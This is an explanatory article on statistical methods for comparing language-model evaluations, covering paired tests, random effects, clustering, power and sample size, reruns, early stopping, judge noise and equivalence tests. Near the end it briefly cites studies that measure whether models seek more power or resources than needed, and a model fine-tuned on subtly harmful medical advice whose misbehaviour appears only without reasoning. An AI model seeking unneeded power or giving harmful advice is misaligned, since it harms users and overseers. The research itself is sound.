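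Many analyses include uᵢ but leave out vᵢ, which assumes that the tool multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor on every task. Prediction noise is then the only source of error in the estimate, so more runs would shrink the standard error towards zero even with ten tasks. This is the same mistake as choosing the wrong error term in ANOVA. On the ten-task data, the model without vᵢ would give a p-value close to the 0.01 of the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which also ignores variation in the tool's effect. In R's lme4 package, writing `(1 + tool | task)` instead of `(1 | task)` adds vᵢ.

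Even with vᵢ included, the regression can give a poor answer when there are few tasks. Ten tasks provide little information about how much the effect varies, and software sometimes estimates the spread as zero, in which case the model becomes the one without vᵢ. A paired t-test on the task averages avoids this problem. The regression is worth the extra effort when run counts are very uneven or when the experiment has several sources of variation, such as tasks and prompt templates.

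Its results are also easy to misread, because e raised to the power β₁ is an odds ratio, and the same odds ratio adds far more percentage points to the success rate on a task at 50% than on one at 90%.

An odds ratio within tasks is also larger than the one computed from overall pass rates. Suppose a tool multiplies the odds by 4 on two tasks, raising one from 20% to 50% and the other from 80% to 94%. The average rises from 50% to 72%, an odds ratio of 2.6. Both ratios are correct, but 4 is the effect on a single task and 2.6 is the effect on the average over tasks of different difficulty. To report percentage points, the researcher can use the fitted model to predict each task's success probability in both conditions, then average the differences.

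### Eight models and three runs

Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, used this kind of regression to compare eight models on 105 maths problems. Each model attempted every problem three times in each of four setups, in English or Spanish and with or without an instruction to reason step by step. The temperature was 0.7, and the researchers checked all the answers by hand.

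Grok-4 scored highest with 79.7%, followed by o3-mini with 77.5% and Claude Opus 4 with 63.8%. The other models scored lower on average. The odds ratio for o3-mini against Grok-4 was 0.79, but its 95% interval, 0.53 to 1.17, includes 1, so it's unclear which of the two was better.

The regression had one random intercept for each problem and another for each combination of problem and run number. It had no term for how a particular model's performance varied from problem to problem. The paper's qualitative analysis suggests that this variation was real, since o3-mini outperformed Grok-4 on eight problems that involve picturing shapes in space, while Grok-4 had an advantage on problems where long, careful calculation helps. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow to apply to other maths problems. The intercept for problem and run number doesn't account for this variation, because the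 run numbers are arbitrary.

Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues also report that using three runs instead of one did not change which models differed significantly from Grok-4. They attribute this to very large differences, with odds ratios from 6 to 40. They add that no confidence interval included zero on the log-odds scale, but this conflicts with their result for o3-mini, whose odds-ratio interval includes 1, which is zero on the log scale.

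The order of the models was less stable. Three runs of each of the four setups gave 12 single-run leaderboards, and 10 of them had at least one pair of models in a different order than in the combined three-run ranking. This is consistent with the stable verdicts, because models with similar scores can easily swap places while both stay far behind the leader.

### A result that disappeared

A medical study shows how much the choice of random effects can matter. In *Affiliation bias in peer review of abstracts by a large language model* (2024), von Wedel and colleagues had GPT-3.5 decide whether to accept 30 research abstracts. They attached each abstract to 30 universities, ten each from a top, middle and low tier, and ran each of the 900 combinations 250 times. GPT-3.5 accepted abstracts 38.4% of the time with top-tier universities, 37.5% with middle-tier ones and 36.7% with low-tier ones.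 With 225,000 decisions, these small differences were highly statistically significant.

In *Establishing best practices in large language model research*, Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data, first with a logistic regression that treated all decisions as independent and then with random effects for abstract and university.

| Comparison with the middle tier | Odds ratio, all decisions independent | Odds ratio, with random effects |
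|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.06), p < 0.001 | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.22), p = 0.27 |
| Low tier | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99), p = 0.002 | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.07), p = 0.36 |

The odds ratios moved slightly further from 1, as expected because the second model measures the effect within abstracts. But the intervals became more than six times as wide on the log scale, and the evidence of bias disappeared.

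Gallo and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of repeated answers, which they measured with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of total variance that lies between groups. The ICC was 0.69. For groups of m observations, correlation multiplies the variance of an average by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC. With 250 runs, the design effect is about 173, so each set of 250 answers carries as much information as 1.45 independent ones.

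That calculation is right for a single acceptance rate, but it does not fully explain the wider intervals. Every university appeared with the same 30 abstracts, so differences in abstract quality cancel when we compare tiers. The intervals widened mainly because each tier contained only ten universities, and GPT-3.5 treated some more favourably than others within the same tier. Like Clark's nouns and verbs, the ten universities are a small sample of a category, and more runs do not make that sample larger.

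In reply to an earlier version of this criticism, von Wedel and colleagues said that repeated answers might count as independent samples, given the model's complexity and randomness. That is reasonable if the question concerns only these 900 prompts, because the runs of each prompt are independent of one another. But a claim about bias towards prestigious universities also covers other abstracts and universities, so testing it requires the random effects. The reanalysis does not show that GPT-3.5 was unbiased either, because its interval includes odds of acceptance up to 22% higher for the top tier.

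### Tasks that come in groups

Benchmarks often contain several questions about one text, or several bugs from one software repository. If a tool helps with one bug in a repository, it will probably help with others there too, so the tasks are not independent. Statisticians call such groups *clusters*. The documentation for *clust.bin.pair*, an R package on CRAN for this kind of data, gives a dental example, in which two teeth from the same patient are more alike than teeth from different patients.

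Miller adapts the *clustered standard error* from the social sciences. For a paired comparison, the researcher calculates how far each task's change is from the average change, adds up these distances within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, and adds up the squares:

SE = √(Σ (cluster total)²)/N

Suppose the ten tasks come from five repositories, two from each, and tasks 2 and 4, which each gained four passes, share a repository. The average change is 1 pass, so each of these tasks is 3 above average, and their repository's total difference from the average is 6. If the other pairs are tasks 1 and 3, 5 and 7, 6 and 8, and 9 and 10, their totals are −2, −3, 1 and −2. The squares of the five totals add up to 54, so the standard error is √54/10 = 0.73 passes, or 14.7 percentage points. The same formula with each task as its own cluster gives 10.6 points. If tasks within a cluster are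 unrelated, positive and negative differences tend to cancel, and the two versions give similar results.

Miller compared the two kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What a cluster is | Clustered standard error | Ordinary standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One maths question in several languages | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 |
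| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 |

MGSM has a ratio of 1.88 because its 2,500 questions are the same 250 questions in ten languages, and a model that can solve one in English can often solve it in French. DROP and RACE-H both consist of questions about passages but have very different ratios, so a researcher can't guess the size of the correction from the type of benchmark.

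These ratios apply to one model's score. The correction is usually smaller in a paired comparison, because a passage's difficulty affects both conditions and cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Clustering then matters only if the change in score tends to be similar within a cluster. Kotawala measured this similarity for neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, using the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters, and found a median ICC of only 0.001.

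However, even a tiny correlation matters in large clusters. The subjects have about 859 questions each, so an ICC of 0.001 nearly doubles the variance. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the ICC was 0.036, which multiplies the variance by 31.5.

Kotawala calls a gap "unresolved" if the benchmark has too few questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. Of the 9 neighbouring pairs, 4 were unresolved when all questions were treated as independent, and 6 when questions were clustered by subject. Resolving the 6.6-point gap between the fourth and fifth models would take 432 independent questions but 13,621 clustered ones, more than the 12,032 in the benchmark.

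The result depends on how the clusters are defined. Splitting each subject in half left 5 pairs unresolved, and random clusters left 4, as expected. Grouping the questions into four levels of difficulty left all 9 unresolved, but Kotawala defined difficulty by how well the same ten models did, so that grouping depends partly on the results it is meant to test.

Whether subjects should count as clusters at all depends on what the reader wants to know. Miller's formula assumes that clusters are independent draws from a larger population. That is plausible for passages in DROP, since its creators could have used thousands of others, but the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro are closer to a fixed list. If a reader wants to know which model is better at this mix of subjects, differences between subjects are part of the answer and need no correction. The 6 unresolved pairs matter to a reader who wants to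 know whether the ranking would hold for subjects outside the benchmark.

### McNemar's test for clusters

The adjusted McNemar test in *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which Durkalski and colleagues proposed in 2003, handles clusters directly. Its statistic for the ten-task data was 2.63 with each task as a cluster of repeated runs. If the five repositories are the clusters instead, their average changes are 0, 4, −0.5, 1.5 and 0 passes. The statistic is then the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares, 5²/18.5 = 1.35 (p ≈ 0.25).

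Averaging within clusters first gives every cluster the same weight, so a repository with two bugs counts as much as one with 50. Miller's formula gives every task the same weight. If a tool works better in large repositories than in small ones, the two methods estimate different averages, and the researcher should decide beforehand which one matters.

To handle clustered tasks, the other methods only need to keep each cluster whole. The bootstrap resamples repositories with all their tasks, and the sign-flip test flips the signs of all the tasks in a repository together. The five repositories have total changes of 0, 8, −1, 3 and 0 passes. Flipping a zero changes nothing, so there are only 2³ = 8 combinations, and the p-value is 4/8, or 0.5.

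R-bloggers' *Analyzing a binary outcome arising out of within-cluster, pair-matched randomization* (2019) considers several regressions alongside Durkalski's test. One common choice is *generalized estimating equations* (GEE). The researcher first guesses roughly how observations in a cluster are correlated, for example that any two are equally correlated. The software fits a regression using this guess, then calculates standard errors from the actual variation in results between clusters, so they remain approximately valid even if the guess is wrong. With logistic regression, the result is an odds ratio for the average over all tasks, like the 2.6 in the two-task example, rather than the larger odds ratio for a single task.

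*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026) uses several of these methods to audit five language models on the same 100 questions about orthodontics. It compares all five models with Cochran's Q, then each pair with McNemar's test. The five responses to one question are not independent, so it compares kinds of question using GEE with each question as a cluster. It also fits a logistic model with a random intercept for each question to measure how strong the clustering is.

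GEE and clustered standard errors need many clusters, preferably several dozen, because they estimate the noise from the variation between clusters. With few clusters, the standard errors tend to be too small. A benchmark of 500 bugs from 12 repositories provides only 12 clusters for estimating whether a tool would help in other repositories.

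## How many tasks and runs are needed, and what do extra comparisons cost?

An experiment can use the right test and still be too small to detect a real effect. Researchers can calculate in advance how large the experiment should be from the smallest effect worth detecting, the expected noise and the desired power. The usual target is 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect of that size.

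### One run per task

With one run per condition, the change on each task is +1, −1 or 0. If D is the expected share of discordant pairs and δ is the true change in pass rate, the average squared change is D, so the variance of the changes is D − δ². The number of tasks needed is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²)/δ² = 7.85 × (D − δ²)/δ²

The 1.96 keeps false positives at 5%, and the 0.84 raises the power from 50% to 80%. They add up to 2.8, so the expected change must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Kotawala calls this the McNemar-Connor formula, after R. J. Connor, who published on sample sizes for paired proportions in 1987.

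The 100-task example had 25% discordant pairs and an 11-point gain, so the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 − 0.0121)/0.0121, or about 155 tasks. With 100 tasks, the power was 62%, so about four in ten such experiments would fail to detect a true 11-point gain from the tool.

| True gain | 10% discordant | 25% discordant | 40% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 71 tasks | 189 | 307 |
| 5 points | 307 | 778 | 1,248 |
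| 2 points | 1,955 | 4,898 | 7,842 |

Halving the gain to be detected roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. A researcher can estimate D from a pilot or an earlier comparison of similar models, but δ should be the smallest gain that would make the tool worth using. The gain seen in a small pilot is a poor choice for δ because it is noisy and people tend to follow up the pilots that went well. If the tasks come in groups, the researcher also has to multiply the total by the design effect.

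Kotawala used the formula to check published gaps between five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models had answered the same questions on four benchmarks, for 40 comparisons in total. In 11 of them, the benchmark was too small to detect the gap with 80% power. These 11 consisted of all 7 gaps of up to 2 points and 4 of the 10 gaps between 2 and 5 points. In the most extreme case, 241 questions were answered correctly by only one of the two models, 121 by one and 120 by the other. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 2.4 million questions.

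A gap between two models can be statistically significant and still "unresolved", because a resolved gap must be at least 2.8 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. The gap between gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag had a chi-square p-value of 0.049, but a benchmark would need 20,255 questions to detect a gap of that size reliably, about twice as many as HellaSwag has. For a single pair of models, as Kotawala acknowledges, the verdict adds no information beyond the p-value, but it is more useful to someone designing the next benchmark.

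Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that can halve the calculated number of questions. Suppose two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results. The correct number of questions is 1,028. The shortcut takes the answer from a calculator for unpaired data and multiplies it by 1 − 0.3 to allow for the pairing. This works if the calculator returns 1,471, the number per group for comparing two separate groups, but some formulas return 736, and the shortcut then gives 515. Kotawala attributes the 736 to a textbook formula, G\*Power and R's pwr package. The two-group function in pwr normally returns 1,471, so the 736 may come from a one-group setting. Using D − δ² directly avoids the problem.

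The share of a benchmark's tasks needed to compare agents depends on the benchmark and on the question being asked. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed comparisons between agents using only part of each benchmark. On AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough to meet the study's targets for accuracy and for the share of comparisons with a clear result. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On the smaller SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough, because 27% of the comparisons still had no clear result. However, 35% of SWE-bench Lite was enough to determine whether one agent led by at least 10 points.

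### Several runs per task

With K runs per task in each condition, Miller's formula from earlier gives the variance of the mean change. It becomes simpler if we add the run-to-run variances of the two conditions together and call the sum the *prediction variance*:

variance of the mean change = (data variance + prediction variance/K)/N

Here the *data variance* is the variance of the true change across tasks. Suppose it is 0.02 (a standard deviation of 14 points) and the prediction variance is 0.20.

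| Tasks | Runs per task | Runs per condition | Standard error | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.7 points | 13.1 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | no limit | no limit | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.1 | 5.9 |

With 100 tasks, the standard error never falls below 1.4 points, however many times the model runs them. Running 500 tasks once takes as many calls as running 100 tasks five times, but gives a standard error of 2.1 points instead of 2.4. For the same number of calls, adding tasks always lowers the standard error more than adding reruns, because new tasks reduce both kinds of noise. The advantage is small here because most of the noise is prediction noise.

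Reruns are the better investment when tasks are scarce or expensive to write. If creating a task costs as much as c pairs of runs (one run in each condition), the most efficient number of runs per task is

K = √(c × prediction variance/data variance)

In this example the ratio of the variances is 10, so K should be about 3 if a new task costs as much as one pair of runs, and 10 if it costs as much as ten pairs.

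The ten-task example was much too small. If the tool's true effect is 20 points, ten tasks with five runs each give only about a one-in-three chance of a significant result. Reaching 80% power would take about 27 similar tasks with five runs each, or just over 60 with one run each.

Miller considers a similar case with 198 questions and more data noise. Going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5, but by the same formula, more runs cannot bring it below 6.6. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) simulated different ways to allocate a fixed budget when estimating a model's accuracy on MMLU and found that running each question three times wasted most of the calls.

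Planning requires separate estimates of the two variances, so the pilot needs at least two runs per task. The researcher gets the data variance by subtracting the prediction noise from the variance of the measured changes, as in the ten-task example. When Wang skipped this subtraction, using five runs per question on MATH500, the estimated data variance was off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

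### How large the two kinds of noise are in practice

Wang measured both kinds of noise for a large number of model pairs. In the HumanEval comparison from earlier, pairing and averaging do far more together than either does alone:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 | 8 |
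| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Pairing models on the same tasks removes the noise from differences in task difficulty, and averaging over repeated runs reduces the prediction noise. If only one is used, the other source of noise still dominates.

Wang also compared two versions of a model on SWE-bench Verified at each stage of training. An unpaired analysis did not detect a difference between them. In a paired analysis with one run per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors (p = 0.09). Averaging the results of five consecutive stages raised it to 3.5 (p = 0.0005). The formula predicts an increase to 3.6, given the one-to-six ratio of data noise to prediction noise in this comparison.

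Wang finds that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons, so reruns are usually worthwhile. This finding depends on the models being similar. Language models with similar training tend to do badly on the same questions, so the true difference between them varies little from question to question. A calculator or a search engine might greatly improve performance on some tasks and have no effect on others, which would make data noise much larger. The finding also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what code does, prediction noise exceeded data noise at temperature 0.8, but data noise was larger at 0.2. All of Wang's benchmarks score answers for correctness, and the analysis does not adjust for clustered questions.

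With enough runs, tiny differences also become significant. Wang gives the hypothetical example of two models that answer each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly 60% and 61% of the time. Averaging over runs can show that the second model is better, but a majority vote over many answers to each question would bring both to 100%.

A recommended number of runs may account for only one kind of noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Both numbers follow from a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs if each run counts as one observation. They therefore appear to account only for prediction noise, the variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, and a claim about other tasks would need more evidence.

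### Why lowering the temperature is no substitute

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove prediction noise, because this can turn that noise into data noise, which reruns can't reduce.

Miller considers a set of true-or-false questions on which a model's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance of its score is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4 with one run. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every success probability above one half becomes 1 and every other one becomes 0. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance rises to 1/4, so the total with one run is unchanged and averaging over runs no longer reduces it. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval fit this, since the total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

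Lowering the temperature can also change the score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while another solved about 64% at both of its temperature settings. The variation between runs did not shrink at temperature 0. The researcher should use the temperature people will use in practice.

For multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single token, a better way to remove prediction noise is to use the model's probability of the correct answer as the score. In Miller's example, this reduces the variance by two thirds, as much as an unlimited number of runs would.

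### Testing several interventions

A researcher who tests three useless tools at the 0.05 level has up to a 14% chance of at least one false positive. With 20 tools, it could be as high as 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of three tools would need a p-value below 0.0167. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but a stricter threshold requires more tasks:

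| Comparisons | Threshold for each | Increase in tasks | Tasks needed for an 11-point gain, 25% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | none | 155 |
| 3 | 0.0167 | 33% | 206 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 70% | 262 |
| 40 | 0.00125 | 111% | 326 |

The number of tasks needed grows slowly as comparisons are added. Testing ten tools properly takes less than twice as many tasks as testing one, though each tool still needs its own runs. Applying the correction for multiple comparisons to Kotawala's 40 comparisons raises the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14.

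*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer null hypotheses. With three comparisons, the researcher compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If three tools have p-values of 0.012, 0.021 and 0.20, only the first is significant with Bonferroni, but the first two are with Holm. The only reason to prefer Bonferroni is that it is easier to explain and plan for.

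Someone screening dozens of prompts may accept a few false positives as long as most of the selected prompts work. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* suits this purpose because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

All of these methods require the researcher to decide beforehand which comparisons count. The researcher can name a single main comparison, which then needs no correction. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, an experiment on coding agents with a limited number of tokens. Their main comparison was whether telling an agent about a medium limit changed how many bugs it fixed. With a tighter limit, they found a drop of 4.2 points (95% interval −8.1 to −0.2), which they describe as significant only before correction. This is weak evidence because it is one of many secondary comparisons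 and its interval barely excludes zero.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a researcher plans to run 500 tasks but calculates the p-value after every 100 and stops as soon as it is below 0.05. If the tool has no effect, this will produce a significant result about 14% of the time. If the researcher kept adding tasks and testing indefinitely, the p-value would eventually fall below 0.05 every time.

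If the researcher decides in advance to look at the results five times, at equal intervals, a significance threshold of about 0.016 at each look keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. This raises the maximum number of tasks by about 23%, but the experiment will often stop before reaching that maximum.

An *anytime-valid* test allows any number of looks at any time. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on whether each discordant pair will be a gain or a loss. If the intervention has no effect, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore reject the null hypothesis as soon as the gambler has $20, without planning when to look. A simple way to bet is to spread the $1 evenly over every possible share of gains. After b gains and c losses, the gambler then has

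2^(b + c)/((b + c + 1) × C)

dollars, where C is the number of orders in which b gains and c losses can occur. For the 18 gains and 7 losses in the 100-task example, C is 480,700 and the gambler has only $2.70. A split of 20 to 5 would give about $24 and end the experiment.

Kotawala uses a nearly identical test. In simulations based on two real pairs of models, its false-positive rates were 3.5% and 4.3%, and it needed about twice as many questions on average as a test with a fixed sample size. On MMLU-Pro, the number of questions needed to distinguish the fifth and sixth models from each other rises from 5,787 to about 12,400, slightly more than the benchmark has.

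That tradeoff is worthwhile for a leaderboard that people check continuously. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applied anytime-valid methods to 395 models. Among the top twenty on MMLU, they certified half of the true pairwise orderings by the middle of the benchmark. Most of the 395 models were far from the top three, so their evaluation could stop early. For a single experiment with a known budget, planned looks require less data.

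Another approach is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, regardless of which condition is ahead. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, recommends continuing until the confidence interval is narrower than a chosen width. A demonstration on HumanEval used a minimum of 30 runs of the whole benchmark and a target width of 1 percentage point. A small Gemini model with a 93.4% success rate met the target after 30 runs, while a Qwen model with more variable scores and an average of 82.4% needed 67.

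This rule creates much less bias than stopping on a low p-value, but the interval can still be too narrow for the researcher's question. Ortin's interval accounts only for variation between reruns of the same 164 problems. For Gemini it is about ±0.4 points. An interval that also allowed for a different sample of problems would be about ±3.2 points, and extra runs, however many, would not narrow that wider interval much.

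*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian version, which updates a probability distribution for the model's performance as results arrive. It assumes that the tasks come in random order and that the model doesn't change during the evaluation. Both assumptions matter for every kind of early stopping. Many benchmarks list their questions by subject or difficulty, so the first 200 may be unlike the rest. The evaluation software Inspect can shuffle them, but doesn't by default.

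### Prompt wording and automated judges

Prompt wording and the choice of judge add noise that repeating runs or adding tasks does not measure. If a researcher uses one prompt and one judge throughout, more tasks will narrow the confidence interval, but the result will depend just as much on those choices.

Messing measured this for safety ratings. Three language models judged whether 141 responses were safe, using five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight repetitions of each combination. Disagreement between the models about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, while the wording accounted for less than 5%. A standard error based on a single setup was 43% too small, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% of the time. For ratings of political ideology on a five-point scale, single-setup intervals contained it only 49% of the time.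 Intervals that included all the measured sources of variation contained the true value 93% of the time in both cases.

These figures are for single scores. A paired comparison should do better, because a judge that scores all answers strictly lowers both conditions equally and the effect cancels out. Bias remains if the judge's scores depend on something the intervention changes. For example, if a tool makes answers longer and the judge gives longer answers higher scores, the tool will appear to help on every task. Adding tasks won't reveal the mistake, but using a second judge from a different company might.

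Flexible setups also let researchers or companies pick the best result. In Messing's simulation, a developer who tried ten configurations and reported only the highest score gained 0.26 points on the five-point scale. Averaging each score over five wordings and three judges reduced this gain by 46%, compared with only 12% for eight wordings and one judge.

Wording mattered much more in the experiment by Nabi and colleagues. Their agents attempted 136 bug fixes four times in each condition, under the same token limit. They fixed 53.5% with no extra sentence in the prompt and 57.9% with a sentence stating the limit. A researcher comparing only these two conditions would have seen a gain of 4.4 points. But the agents fixed 60.7% with a placebo, an irrelevant sentence of similar length saying that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations.

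Agents told the limit scored 2.8 points lower than agents given the placebo (interval −6.2 to +0.7). The placebo raised the success rate by 7.2 points over no sentence (interval 4.0 to 10.5). Pairing, repeated runs and the correct test would not have shown that the measured gain, though real, had nothing to do with the budget. A test of a new instruction should therefore include a neutral instruction of the same length, and ideally several, since one irrelevant sentence may have effects of its own.

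### Comparing a model with itself

A researcher can check the whole procedure by running the baseline twice and analysing the second set of runs as if it were the intervention. The true difference is zero, so a significant result should appear only about 5% of the time.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran an unmodified model twice on 220 prompts and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 7. The average difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.08. This comparison works even if the judge is biased, because both sets of answers come from the same distribution and the bias affects them equally. On 40 harder problems with checkable answers, the two runs had different outcomes on 9 (22.5%), which is a useful starting value for D when planning an experiment on similar problems.

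Kaplan's second check used a faster way of running the model that in theory doesn't change the distribution of its answers. During development, the check exposed two software defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

One self-comparison that comes out near zero is weak evidence that a procedure is sound. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran 40 self-comparisons on questions about whether models seek more power or resources than they need. Two of the 40 intervals excluded zero, which is the number expected from a sound procedure, but this result is compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

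Self-comparison also measures prediction noise, but it can't measure data noise, because the true change is zero on every task. And it can't detect a judge's preference for something that only the intervention produces. In the second study, inconsistency in the automated scorer caused only 2 to 16% of the noise, and Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better scorer would. That range isn't directly comparable to Messing's 44%, because Kaplan scored the same answers twice with the same model, while Messing compared different judges, which can each be very consistent and still disagree with one another.

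### How to claim that nothing changed

To claim that two conditions are practically the same, the researcher needs an *equivalence test*, the two-sided counterpart of a non-inferiority test. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and runs a one-sided test in each direction at the 5% level. Both tests are significant if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

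The earlier variation with 14 gains and 11 losses on 100 tasks has a 90% interval from about −5 to 11 points, so it does not show equivalence even with a margin of 10 points. If a quarter of the pairs are discordant and the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points requires about 860 tasks, somewhat more than the 778 needed to detect a 5-point gain.

In the study of output quality, Kaplan chose a margin of 0.3 rating points before the main run. The 220 prompts gave an interval of about ±0.11 points. An interval of ±0.2 would have needed only 70 prompts, and one of ±0.05 about 1,100. Storing a model's weights in 4 bits passed the test, but storing them in 3 bits failed, with losses ranging from 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems to 1.1 on multi-step maths.

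How informative a null result is depends on the margin, the smallest effect that would matter. Nabi and colleagues set theirs at 10 points in advance. Their interval of −6.2 to +0.7 lies well within ±10 points, so their null result is informative. With a margin of 5 points, the same data would not establish equivalence, because the 90% interval extends to about −5.7. A company that runs thousands of bug fixes a day might well care about a loss of that size.

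An equivalence result also applies only to the setup tested. In the second study, Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful, and compared it with the same model trained only on good advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the share of acceptable answers differed by 1.2 points, with an interval from −3.2 to 1.4, which is within the 5-point margin. When they answered without reasoning, the difference was 30 points.
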